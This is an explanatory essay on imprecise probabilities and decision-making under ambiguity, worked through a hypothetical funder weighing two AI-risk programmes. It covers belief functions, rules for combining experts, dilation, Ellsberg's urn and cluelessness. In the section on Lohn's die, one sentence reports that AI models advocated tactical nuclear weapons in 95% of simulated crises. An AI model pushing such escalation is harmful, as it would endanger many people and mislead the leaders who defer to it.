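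Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended ranges from the 1970s on, distinguished this state from having an exact belief and being unable to report it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi thought that someone could decline to give a number out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the term "imprecise probability", drew a similar distinction. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga quotes Joyce's view that imprecise beliefs are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", but disagrees, partly because he thinks someone with such beliefs could turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit.

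Ranges also help with the cube factory, where spreading belief evenly over side lengths, face areas or volumes gave three different answers. A committee can include a member for each way of spreading belief, so we don't have to pick one. Elga gives an example with no obvious scale for spreading belief. A man on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say what probability we should give to the next object being toothpaste.

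People who prefer single numbers reply that they can distinguish the two coins by how much a new toss would change their minds. If the observer is sure that the first coin is fair, another head leaves her probability of heads at 1/2. If she starts by treating every possible bias of the second coin as equally likely, one head raises her probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3. This is a good reply, but it assumes that every bias is equally likely, which her evidence doesn't show. It also gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin today, as many people would. She may not need one, since doubt about the odds doesn't lower her expected winnings.

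Ranges can arise even when every judgement that goes into them is exact. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has two steps, A and B, and an expert gives each a 60% chance of being true. If she doesn't know how they are connected, the laws of probability tell her only that

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If two steps in an argument each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is between 20% and 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives 36%, but that is correct only if the steps are independent. In 2015, Nate Silver multiplied probabilities this way and gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Trump won it, which shows how badly the independence assumption can fail.

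Averaging a group's opinions can create a similar problem. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing and the other gives each 2/3. On average, each safeguard has a 1/2 chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or 5/18. If the failures were independent, it would be 1/4. The average therefore treats the failures as dependent, even though both experts think they are independent. A committee that keeps the two opinions separate can preserve that agreement.

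A range can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts. If one reliable witness says a coin is biased towards heads and an equally reliable witness says it is biased towards tails, the range should be wide because of the conflict. Someone who hears that the risk from AI is "between 0.1% and 25%" can't tell whether the experts have little evidence or have a lot and disagree about what it means.

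For this reason, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend describing the evidence along with the range. An evaluator might say that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, meaning they think an error is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as one head in one toss. The evaluator then rates the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak.

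### Lohn's die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes a related way of describing the risk of an AI catastrophe. He thinks this risk involves much more ignorance than randomness. For example, researchers may find that AI models advocate using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but they would still be ignorant of how real crises will develop and how far leaders will defer to the models.

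Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. A player has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, but the other three are hidden. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the belief in a star, which here means the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the plausibility of a star, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6. If the player wants a probability, Lohn suggests 1/3, the proportion of visible faces with a star.

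He records such a state of knowledge as a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I.

A courtroom example shows why ignorance should be represented separately from disbelief. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony gives the jury a belief of 0.8 in his guilt. The remaining 0.2 is ignorance, not belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her testimony is no evidence either way.

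Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the mathematics, and Shafer set it out in a 1976 book. The mathematics is closely related to the theory of ranges because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every belief function of this kind gives the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions. The player's triplet is therefore consistent with any probability of a star from 1/6 to 4/6.

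Lohn applies this to the 250-fold gap between the sceptics, who started at 0.1%, and the concerned experts, who started at 25%. He converts a triplet into a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N)

which leaves out ignorance altogether. The sceptics' triplet could be (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5), and the concerned group's could be (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). The formula then gives 0.001 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group, although both have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would disagree about how much evidence there is against catastrophe, and about how much they don't know.

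This shows only that such a disagreement is possible. Lohn thinks the two groups probably did differ in belief, judging by the reasons they gave. The sceptics' triplet also has a plausibility of about 0.5, which means that half of the relevant information is missing and could all point to catastrophe. Someone who puts a risk at 1 in 1,000 may not agree with that, and nobody has asked the sceptics whether they do.

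His practical advice doesn't depend on these figures. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A minister would want to know whether an expert who answers 25% means (0.25, 0.75, 0), which makes catastrophe fairly implausible, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), which makes it almost entirely plausible on hardly any evidence.

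### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. To combine their estimates, Lohn first has to decide how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%.

If the remainder of each expert's probability is all ignorance, the triplets are (0.15, 0, 0.85) and (0.2, 0, 0.8). Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so they can't conflict. The combined belief is the chance that at least one has good evidence, which is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. The combined plausibility is 1.

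If neither expert is ignorant of anything, the triplets are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the entries gives four products:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- A points to catastrophe and B doesn't: 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12
- B points to catastrophe and A doesn't: 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17

The last two combinations are impossible, and they add up to a conflict of 0.29. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives (0.042, 0.958, 0). Under Ronald Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives (0.03, 0.68, 0.29). The two rules give similar beliefs, but the plausibility of catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.32 under Yager's.

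The rules give much closer results if the experts are unreliable. Suppose an analyst thinks each expert is only 30% reliable. She multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, so A becomes (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and B becomes (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). The conflict is now less than 0.03, so how she handles it hardly affects the result.

| How the analyst reads the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
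|---|---|---|---|
| All the rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| No ignorance | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| No ignorance | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The experts said 15% and 20% in every row, but the combined belief changes by a factor of ten depending on how the analyst interprets what they left unsaid. Lohn is therefore right that someone should ask the experts what they meant.

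### Problems with the method

The formula p = C/(C + N) gives absurd results when there is no evidence on one side. When everything left over was ignorance, B's triplet was (0.2, 0, 0.8), which the formula turns into 0.2/0.2, or certainty. Even the much weaker evidence in (0.0001, 0, 0.9999) becomes certainty. An analyst who split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead get 0.6 for B. For the star on the die, the even split gives 5/12, whereas Lohn gets 1/3 by treating the hidden faces as if they resembled the visible ones.

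The 250-fold gap also depends on the formula. If the analyst splits the ignorance evenly, Lohn's triplets for the two groups become probabilities of about 25% and 50%, which differ only by a factor of two. Leaving a triplet as a range from C to C + I would be safer than converting it to a single probability.

Dempster's rule has a hidden starting point. When neither expert is ignorant, it gives the same answer as Bayes's rule does for two independent experts who both began at 50%:

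combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / starting odds

A's odds are 15 to 85 and B's are 20 to 80. If both experts started from even odds, their combined odds are about 0.044, or a probability of 4.2%. Each has apparently found evidence of safety, because each has come down from 50%, and their combined evidence is stronger. If both started at 1% instead, each has found strong evidence of danger, and the same formula gives a probability of about 81%. Hardly anyone starts by giving an AI catastrophe an even chance, so the 4.2% shouldn't reassure anyone until the experts have said where they started.

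The rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Suppose ten experts read the same few papers and all say 20%. If they each assign the other 80% to the event not happening, Dempster's rule gives odds of (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. If the other 80% is ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The sensible answer is 20%, because all ten rely on the same evidence. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the experts' figures for each outcome, takes a root and rescales the results to add up to 1. It gives about 17% for A and B with no ignorance, and 20% for the ten experts. People who study AI risk tend to read the same arguments and know one another, so logarithmic pooling will usually suit their estimates better than Dempster's or Yager's rule.

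Lohn concedes that the rules can produce paradoxes. In a simple case, one expert gives 99% to no harm and 1% to catastrophe, and another gives 99% to moderate harm and 1% to catastrophe. Catastrophe is the only outcome that both think possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Bayes's rule would do the same with these numbers, and the mistake is to let either expert give an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Yager's rule instead gives almost complete ignorance, which seems a better description of two experts who contradict each other.

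He also accepts that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He wants to communicate risk better, and he expects the high plausibility figures to motivate stronger policies. They might, but a claim about AI can have a high plausibility just because nobody knows much about it. The claim that AI will cure most diseases by 2100 could have as high a plausibility as the claim that it will kill everyone, so anyone who quotes one figure should be ready to quote the other.

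Ignorance is not a sufficient reason to give up estimating. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, agree that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely ignorance. There is little historical data, and developers fit these systems to data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. But Touzet and colleagues recommend breaking each danger into a chain of steps, asking calibrated experts about each step, and stating the uncertainty openly. An analyst could ask the experts Lohn's two questions about each step, which they would probably find easier to answer than the same questions about the end of the world.

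### Learning less by finding out more

Evidence can widen a range, although it usually sharpens our opinions. The philosopher Roger White devised an example in which a friend has in mind a claim X that you know nothing about, so your range for it runs from 0 to 1. Your friend takes a fair coin and writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. He has covered the coin's markings, so you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with X facing up.

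Before the toss, every member of your committee gave heads a probability of 1/2. The coin has landed with X facing up, so it shows heads if and only if X is true. Each member must now give heads the same probability they give X, whether that is 10% or 90%. Your range for heads has widened from exactly 1/2 to everything from 0 to 1. It would have widened just as much if the coin had landed with not-X facing up, an effect philosophers call dilation.

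A safety test could have the same effect. Suppose a laboratory gives a new safeguard an even chance of working and tests it with a detector, but has no idea whether the detector is wired backwards. Whether the detector's light turns green or red, the laboratory's probability that the safeguard works widens from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0 to 1.

White thinks this shows that something is wrong with ranges, because watching the toss seems to give you no evidence about heads. Defenders of ranges reply that it does give you evidence, unless X is exactly 50% likely, but you don't know whether that evidence favors heads or tails. If several people who each gave X a different exact probability watched the toss, they would agree about heads beforehand and disagree afterwards, and nobody would think they had made a mistake.

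White's case also appears to violate the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, your belief today should match what you expect to believe later (the Reflection Principle). You know before the toss that your range for heads will soon be 0 to 1, so it seems your range should already be 0 to 1. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account and the principle together can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of ranges would then have to reject the principle or accept an exact belief in this case. They usually answer that each member of the committee obeys the principle. A member who thinks X is 90% likely will give heads 90% after one result and 10% after the other, which averages to the original 50%. The committee's range is the same after either result, but each member's opinion within it can differ.

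That answer removes the contradiction but leaves a practical difficulty. The mathematician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice for someone with exact probabilities, which is why a study of S could be worth up to 900 lives to the funder. If the funder holds a range instead, a study could leave the funder less able to choose. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't unique to ranges, though someone with an exact probability for everything would still avoid it.

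### Learning nothing at all

The widest ranges have the opposite problem, which philosophers call inertia: no evidence can narrow them. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time (H₁) or one-third of the time (H₂), and an observer's range for H₁ runs from 0 to 1. Bayes's rule says

new odds on H₁ = old odds × P(evidence | H₁) / P(evidence | H₂)

Each head doubles every member's odds on H₁, so ten heads in a row multiply them by 1,024. But the committee includes members who started with odds of one in a million, one in a billion, and so on without limit. Whatever opinion a member held before the tosses, another member holds it afterwards. The observer's range is therefore still 0 to 1, as it would be after a thousand heads.

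If her range had run from 1% to 99%, ten heads would have moved it to between 91% and 99.999%. Walley therefore thought that a range covering everything was a trivial model with no practical use, and that a slightly narrower one could respond to evidence well enough. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that we don't need to model anyone with the full range. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise beliefs.

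It is hard to justify leaving out the extremes. If thin evidence calls for a wide range, then having no evidence calls for a range that excludes nothing, and the members at 0.5% belong on the committee as much as those at 1%. An observer who drops the extreme members so that she can learn is relying on something other than her evidence, which was the complaint against single numbers. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for people who think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* suggests that the problem is quite general. Trimming the ends of one range may not be enough, because a committee that excludes nothing would also have members who think past tosses are no guide to future ones.

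Another proposal is to remove members whose predictions fail badly. Those who were almost sure of H₂ gave ten heads in a row a chance of only about 1 in 59,000, so the observer could remove them after the tosses. This would let her learn, but she would have to choose how badly a member must fail to be removed, and philosophers have not yet worked out the details.

Inertia is a reason to distrust anyone who puts AI risk "somewhere between 0 and 100%". Someone whose range ran from 0.12% to 20% would have to raise both ends if they counted the break-ins of 2026 as evidence of danger. Someone who said "0 to 100%" wouldn't have to change their range even after much worse incidents.

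### Where should a range end?

Someone who says "25% to 50%" because she can't quite justify a single number now has two numbers to justify. Explaining why her range starts at 25% and not 24% is no easier than explaining why a single estimate is 40% and not 39%. Lyon (2017) offers a partial solution by combining sets of probabilities with a model of vagueness, so that a probability can belong to the set to some degree. For example, 30% might belong fully, 22% partly and 5% not at all. This removes the sharp cutoff, but someone still has to decide how quickly membership declines.

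She could also give each figure its own probability, as the funder did when it gave S a 90% chance of achieving nothing. But averaging the figures with those probabilities gives a single number, and the probabilities need a justification too.

The forecasters' method of keeping score cannot settle where a range should end either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no score strictly rewards honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If a score penalised only ranges that missed the truth, forecasters would do best by answering "0 to 100%". If it also penalised width, they could do better by giving a narrower range than they believe. So ranges are harder to check than single numbers once the outcomes are known, even though they suit cases where nobody can check the probability.

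Still, an arbitrary end point does harm only when a decision depends on it. Some members of the committee would favour S whether the upper end of the funder's range is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000, but the lower end determines whether all of them do. If the funder can show that S cuts the risk by at least 1 in 500,000, every member expects it to save at least 2,000 lives and prefers it to K. If the range extends below the break-even point of 1 in a million, the members disagree.

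## How can one choose when the probability is only a range?

A funder whose committee disagrees about K and S needs a rule for turning a range of figures into a decision. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, and which one the funder uses may change which programme it funds.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many of these rules try to make sense of an example from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody has revealed. Someone will draw one ball, and you have two choices to make:

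- Either you win $100 if the ball is red, or you win $100 if it is black.
- Either you win $100 if the ball is red or yellow, or you win $100 if it is black or yellow.

People usually pick red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. They know that those bets win with probability 1/3 and 2/3, while the other two depend on the hidden mix. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices, if all they want is the better chance of $100. The first choice implies

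P(red) > P(black)

and the second implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first choice. Making both choices also breaks one of Savage's axioms. In each choice, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet you take, so under the axiom it shouldn't affect which bet you prefer.

This is the standard demonstration of ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi's survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) calls it ubiquitous in the real world. Ellsberg thought people who choose this way are deliberate and orderly. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they don't expect the worst.

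They may still be making a mistake. Someone who dislikes betting on black can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mix of black and yellow, this gives a one in three chance of winning, the same as betting on red. The funder can't do the same with S, because that would require a second programme that works whenever S fails.

### Five rules for a divided committee

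Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known rule, maximin expected utility, in 1989. The chooser scores each option by the lowest expected utility that any member of the committee assigns to it, then picks the option with the highest score. This explains the choices from the urn, since the lowest expected winnings are $33 for red and $0 for black in the first choice, and $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow" in the second. For the funder, the lowest figure is 0 lives for S and 1,000 for K, so it chooses K. It would still choose K if the most optimistic member thought S would certainly prevent the catastrophe, because only the lowest figure for each option counts.

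That seems too gloomy, so a second rule mixes the best and worst cases:

value = a × (highest expected utility) + (1 − a) × (lowest expected utility)

When a = 0, this rule is maximin. S gets a × 100,000 and K gets 1,000, so the funder chooses S if a, the weight on the best case, is more than 1%. A funder who behaved as Ellsberg describes would instead take a weighted average of its best estimate for S, 10,000 lives, and the worst case, zero. It would choose S unless the worst case got more than 90% of the weight, which is much more than Ellsberg's phrase "somewhat more likely" implies.

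Under minimax regret, the chooser compares the options within each possible state of the world. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option in that state, and the chooser picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest. If the funder chooses S and S does nothing, the regret is 1,000 lives. If the funder chooses K and S would have cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, the regret is 100,000 − 1,000, or 99,000 lives. The funder therefore chooses S, because its greatest regret is smaller.

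But adding an option that the funder rejects can change this result. Suppose a third programme would save 99,500 lives if S achieves nothing, and none if S achieves the most it could. The greatest regrets are now 99,500 for S, 99,000 for K and 100,000 for the third programme, so the funder switches from S to K. This switch is hard to justify, because the funder doesn't seem to learn anything about S or K from the third programme.

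Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is more permissive. An option is acceptable if at least one member of the committee gives it the highest expected utility. Both K and S pass, though Levi allowed the chooser to add tests based on their values. A similar rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is at least as good according to every member and better according to at least one. The two rules can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose the funder could split its budget, with half saving 490 lives through K, after some overhead, and the other half achieving half of what S would. No member ranks the split first, so Levi's rule forbids it. Maximality allows it, because members who are hopeful about S prefer the split to K, and members who are doubtful about S prefer the split to S.

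Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth model in 2005. The chooser gives each member of the committee a weight, and puts each member's expected utility through a function that flattens out as it rises before averaging. Suppose the funder gives 90% of the weight to a member who thinks S achieves nothing and 10% to one who expects it to save 100,000 lives, and uses the square root:

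S: 0.9 × √0 + 0.1 × √100,000 ≈ 31.6
K: √1,000 ≈ 31.6

S and K tie exactly. The plain average for S is still 10,000 lives, so the funder's dislike of ambiguity has reduced S's value by nine-tenths. The funder would choose S if the function bent less than the square root, and K if it bent more. Facts about the catastrophe can't settle how much the function should bend.

### Lives saved or deaths?

Maximin favours K only because the funder is counting lives saved. Suppose that S removes a thousandth of whatever risk there is, and the committee's range comes from the risk itself, which members put anywhere from 0 to 10%. S still saves between 0 and 100,000 expected lives. Now count total deaths from the catastrophe, less the lives K saves. For both programmes the worst case is a risk of 10%, and the expected totals are

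K: 100,000,000 − 1,000 = 99,999,000 deaths
S: 100,000,000 − 100,000 = 99,900,000 deaths

Maximin now favours S. The weighted mix also favours S unless the best case gets more than 99% of the weight. In the smooth model, if the funder takes the square root of the number of people left alive, out of about eight billion, the curve is almost straight over the relevant stretch and the model strongly favours S.

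The change of measure would make no difference to someone with one probability, because it would add the same amount to both options. Here the expected number of deaths if the funder did nothing differs from member to member, so the change adds a different amount for each. Minimax regret and Levi's rule avoid the problem by comparing K and S member by member.

So not everyone has to accept that ambiguity counts against S. A critic who relies on this premise has to name a decision rule, and for some rules also has to explain why the funder should count lives saved rather than deaths. Someone who mainly fears the catastrophe itself could use maximin to argue for S.

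### Refusing two good bets

All these rules have costs that expected-utility maximisers avoid. Elga argues that the costs are bad enough to show that a perfectly rational person would have exact probabilities. In his example someone offers you two bets on rain, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

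You know from the start that you will be offered both bets, your opinion about rain won't change between them, and you care only about money. If you accept both, you gain $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is a mistake. Anyone with a single probability of rain will accept at least one. But suppose your probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A is then worth anywhere from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. Levi's rule allows you to refuse A and then refuse B.

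Levi accepted this and saw no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld, another defender of ranges, recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld replied that he was sure a coward by that definition could be rational.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. You could evaluate every bet by the middle of your range, 45%, but then you would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as the exact probability you were trying to avoid. For the funder, using the middle of the range would put S at 50,000 lives, five times the funder's best estimate. You could also narrow your range to 60–80% after refusing A, which would make B attractive, but refusing a bet is no evidence about the weather.

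Or you could resolve to accept B if you refuse A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for rain. When she considers B, she could win or lose the same amounts from it whether or not she has already refused A. So he thinks refusing B can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people whose probabilities are ranges can choose reasonably. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also argues that Elga hasn't made his case. Whether someone refuses both bets also depends on the rule they use. A maximin chooser who judges each bet alone refuses both, but one who looks ahead sees that accepting both guarantees $5 while refusing both guarantees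 nothing, and so accepts both. Elga has since published corrections to his paper that cite work on maximin by Yoaav Isaacs and by Seidenfeld.

Looking ahead is sensible for funders anyway. Suppose one safety programme saves 1,500 lives if AI progress is fast and causes 1,000 deaths if it is slow, while a second saves 1,500 lives if progress is slow and causes 1,000 deaths if it is fast. A committee that disagrees about the pace of progress, and uses maximin on one application at a time, will reject both, even though funding both would save a net 500 lives at either pace.

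### Paying not to know

Looking ahead doesn't always help. The laboratory described earlier has a new safeguard with an even chance of working and a detector that may be wired backwards. Suppose deploying the safeguard will save 1,200 lives if it works and lead to 1,000 deaths if it doesn't. Without a test, the expected gain is 600 − 500, or 100 lives, so the laboratory deploys it.

If the laboratory runs the test first, dilation widens that even chance to the full range. The worst case for deploying is then a loss of 1,000 lives, so under maximin the laboratory does nothing. Because it can work this out beforehand, it would give up almost 100 expected lives to avoid a free test.

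The laboratory could resolve in advance to deploy the safeguard whatever the detector shows, but once the light is on, the same rule will lead it to abandon the plan. Minimax regret avoids this problem here. The greatest regret is 1,000 lives for deploying and 1,200 for doing nothing, so the laboratory deploys with or without the test.

Under the permissive rules, people can also lose by changing their plans midway. Suppose the funder starts with K and can swap it for S, then swap S for a version of K with a handling fee, which saves 990 lives. Maximality permits each swap because each raises expected value under some probability in the range. A funder that makes both swaps saves 990 lives, when it could have kept K and saved 1,000.

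Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, adopt a remedy from the philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz called wise choice. Before starting, the funder discards every plan that leads to a worse result than another plan it could carry out. It may keep K, or swap it for S and stop, but it may not go on to the version with the fee. The funder never has to take an option that it ranks lower.

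Elga's objection about Sally applies here too. A funder who was given S at the outset may swap it for the 990 lives, while one who gave up K to get S may not, although they face the same options. But only the second funder would be finishing a plan that it knows will waste ten lives. That seems a good enough reason to treat them differently, unless one insists that only the future can count. The drawback is that the funder has to remember what it turned down, which a person with exact probabilities doesn't need to do.

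### When nobody can weigh the consequences

So far we have assumed that K's only effect is to save 1,000 lives. Real programmes have effects that last for centuries, and philosophers call the difficulty of weighing these effects "cluelessness".

Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cases of not knowing whether an act will do more good than harm. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. You delay some traffic, which changes when some couples conceive, and one of the resulting children may be a tyrant or a great doctor. You have no more reason to expect the tyrant than the doctor, so it seems fair to let the possibilities cancel out. In complex cases, there are reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh them. A donation that prevents deaths from malaria may increase the population, which could speed up economic growth, or deplete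 resources and make a country less stable.

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Mogensen combines complex cluelessness with the maximality rule and concludes that many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to defend. One of his examples compares malaria nets with a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Kollin and colleagues put invented numbers on it. The nets do 10 units of good now and a wish does 1. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. With the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, and with the nets it is anywhere from 30% to 80%. If p is the chance of running out, the totals are

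Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
Nets: 10 + p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 50, which runs from 15 down to −60

The nets have the higher expected value under some probabilities in the range, and the wish has the higher expected value under others, so maximality permits either. Most people would find it hard to believe that choosing the wish is permissible when the charity providing the nets saves a child's life for a few thousand dollars.

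This problem applies to K as much as to the nets. If paying for K happened to raise the probability of the catastrophe by 2 in a million, through politics, economic growth or anything else, the expected loss would be 2,000 lives, twice as many as K saves.

### Effects nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, extends the argument to the many consequences of our actions that we are unaware of, either because we can describe them only vaguely or because they haven't occurred to us. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he replaces expected value with a version that allows for these consequences, and argues that we can't use that version to compare one strategy with another.

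*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises the argument in three premises. First, to prefer A to B on impartial grounds, you must expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. Second, you have no grounds for expecting this if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is too coarse. If these premises hold, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. The paper adds that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people.

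DiGiovanni gives two reasons to reject the most natural reply, which is that unknown effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. The first is that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make the two directions exactly balanced. The second is that each new discovery would upset the balance. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because if the next discovery is as likely to be welcome as unwelcome, the average effect is still zero today, even though the discovery will change it. The first is harder to dismiss. On the funder's best estimate, S beats K by 9,000 lives, so unknown effects would reverse the result if on average they raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 9 in a million. One would need to be very confident to say that effects nobody has imagined must balance more closely than that.

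Richard Ngo objects that in everyday life our models are also crude and we also overlook things, yet we aren't clueless about whether to take an umbrella. DiGiovanni argues that everyday life is different because we understand how our actions work and have a record of success in similar cases, whereas people who try to improve the far future have neither, and have often discovered considerations that made seemingly good plans look bad. This distinction is reasonable, but it is one of degree, and it is hard to say where saving 1,000 people next year falls on that scale, since their descendants will still be having effects in a thousand years.

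*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, June 2026) offered up to $50,000 for an answer that would change the debate. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, awarded the smaller prizes but not the top one. In the comments, DiGiovanni objects, as Levi does, that any exact credence would be arbitrary. A commenter called Arepo replies that a credence need only be as precise as the decision requires. This reply works well for K and S when S can only help and only the break-even point matters, but less well once the funder includes effects it can't describe. The funder then has to judge whether the average of those effects is above or below some small negative number.

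### What if S backfires?

So far, the lowest value in the range for S has been zero, which assumes that a safety programme cannot do harm. Kollin and colleagues list ways that attempts to prevent catastrophes might cause them. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens could help someone make a weapon, and public warnings could give ideas to people who want to do harm. The table shows what happens if the best case for S stays at 100,000 lives saved and the worst case gets worse.

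| Worst case for S | Choice under maximin | Weight the best case needs before S wins | Greatest regret for S (K's is 99,000) | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | K | 1% | 1,000 | S |
| 10,000 lives lost | K | 10% | 11,000 | S |
| 100,000 lives lost | K | 50.5% | 101,000 | K |

Levi's rule permits both programmes in every row. In the last row, where S could do as much harm as good, even minimax regret narrowly favours K.

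A funder with exact probabilities can tolerate some risk of harm. With a 10% chance of saving 100,000 lives, S still beats K as long as the chance of an equally large backfire is below 9%. But a funder who can't say whether that chance is nearer 2% or 20% again has a range that includes the break-even point.

Greaves and William MacAskill don't think the range for AI safety should be that wide. According to Kollin and colleagues, the two philosophers doubt that any reasonable committee would include a member who thought such work saved as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, given how complicated a grant's effects on the far future are. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, a member whose estimate was just above 0.001 would still choose malaria prevention, which saves about 0.03 lives per $100 by the figures in their own paper.

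### Setting aside the effects one can't assess

Kollin and colleagues want to defend the common-sense view that funding malaria nets is better than funding wishes. They propose bracketing, which means ignoring the consequences about which we are clueless and deciding based on the rest. In the donation case, the funder sets aside the effects on future generations and compares 10 units of good with 1.

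Deciding what to ignore is hard. In the "bottom-up" version, the chooser ignores each person for whom the committee disagrees about which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. This can lead the chooser to pick an option that is certain to do less good in total. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 units to either Bob or Carol, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol gets nothing under A. Nobody knows which of them would benefit under which option, but either way B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11. Because the committee can't agree on which option is better for Bob, or for Carol, a bottom-up chooser ignores them both and picks A because it is better for Ann.

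Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version, in which the chooser looks for the largest groups of people for whom the committee agrees about the total effect. Here the largest group is all three people, so the chooser picks B. A writer called Impartial Partially returns to the first version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026) and presents it as a person-centred response to cluelessness.

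In both versions, a chooser can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because each comparison sets aside different people. Kollin and colleagues extend the top-down version to sequences of choices so that nobody can exploit this circular ranking to make the chooser worse off. They aren't sure theirs is the best extension, and they admit that it may not always recommend gathering information when that seems necessary.

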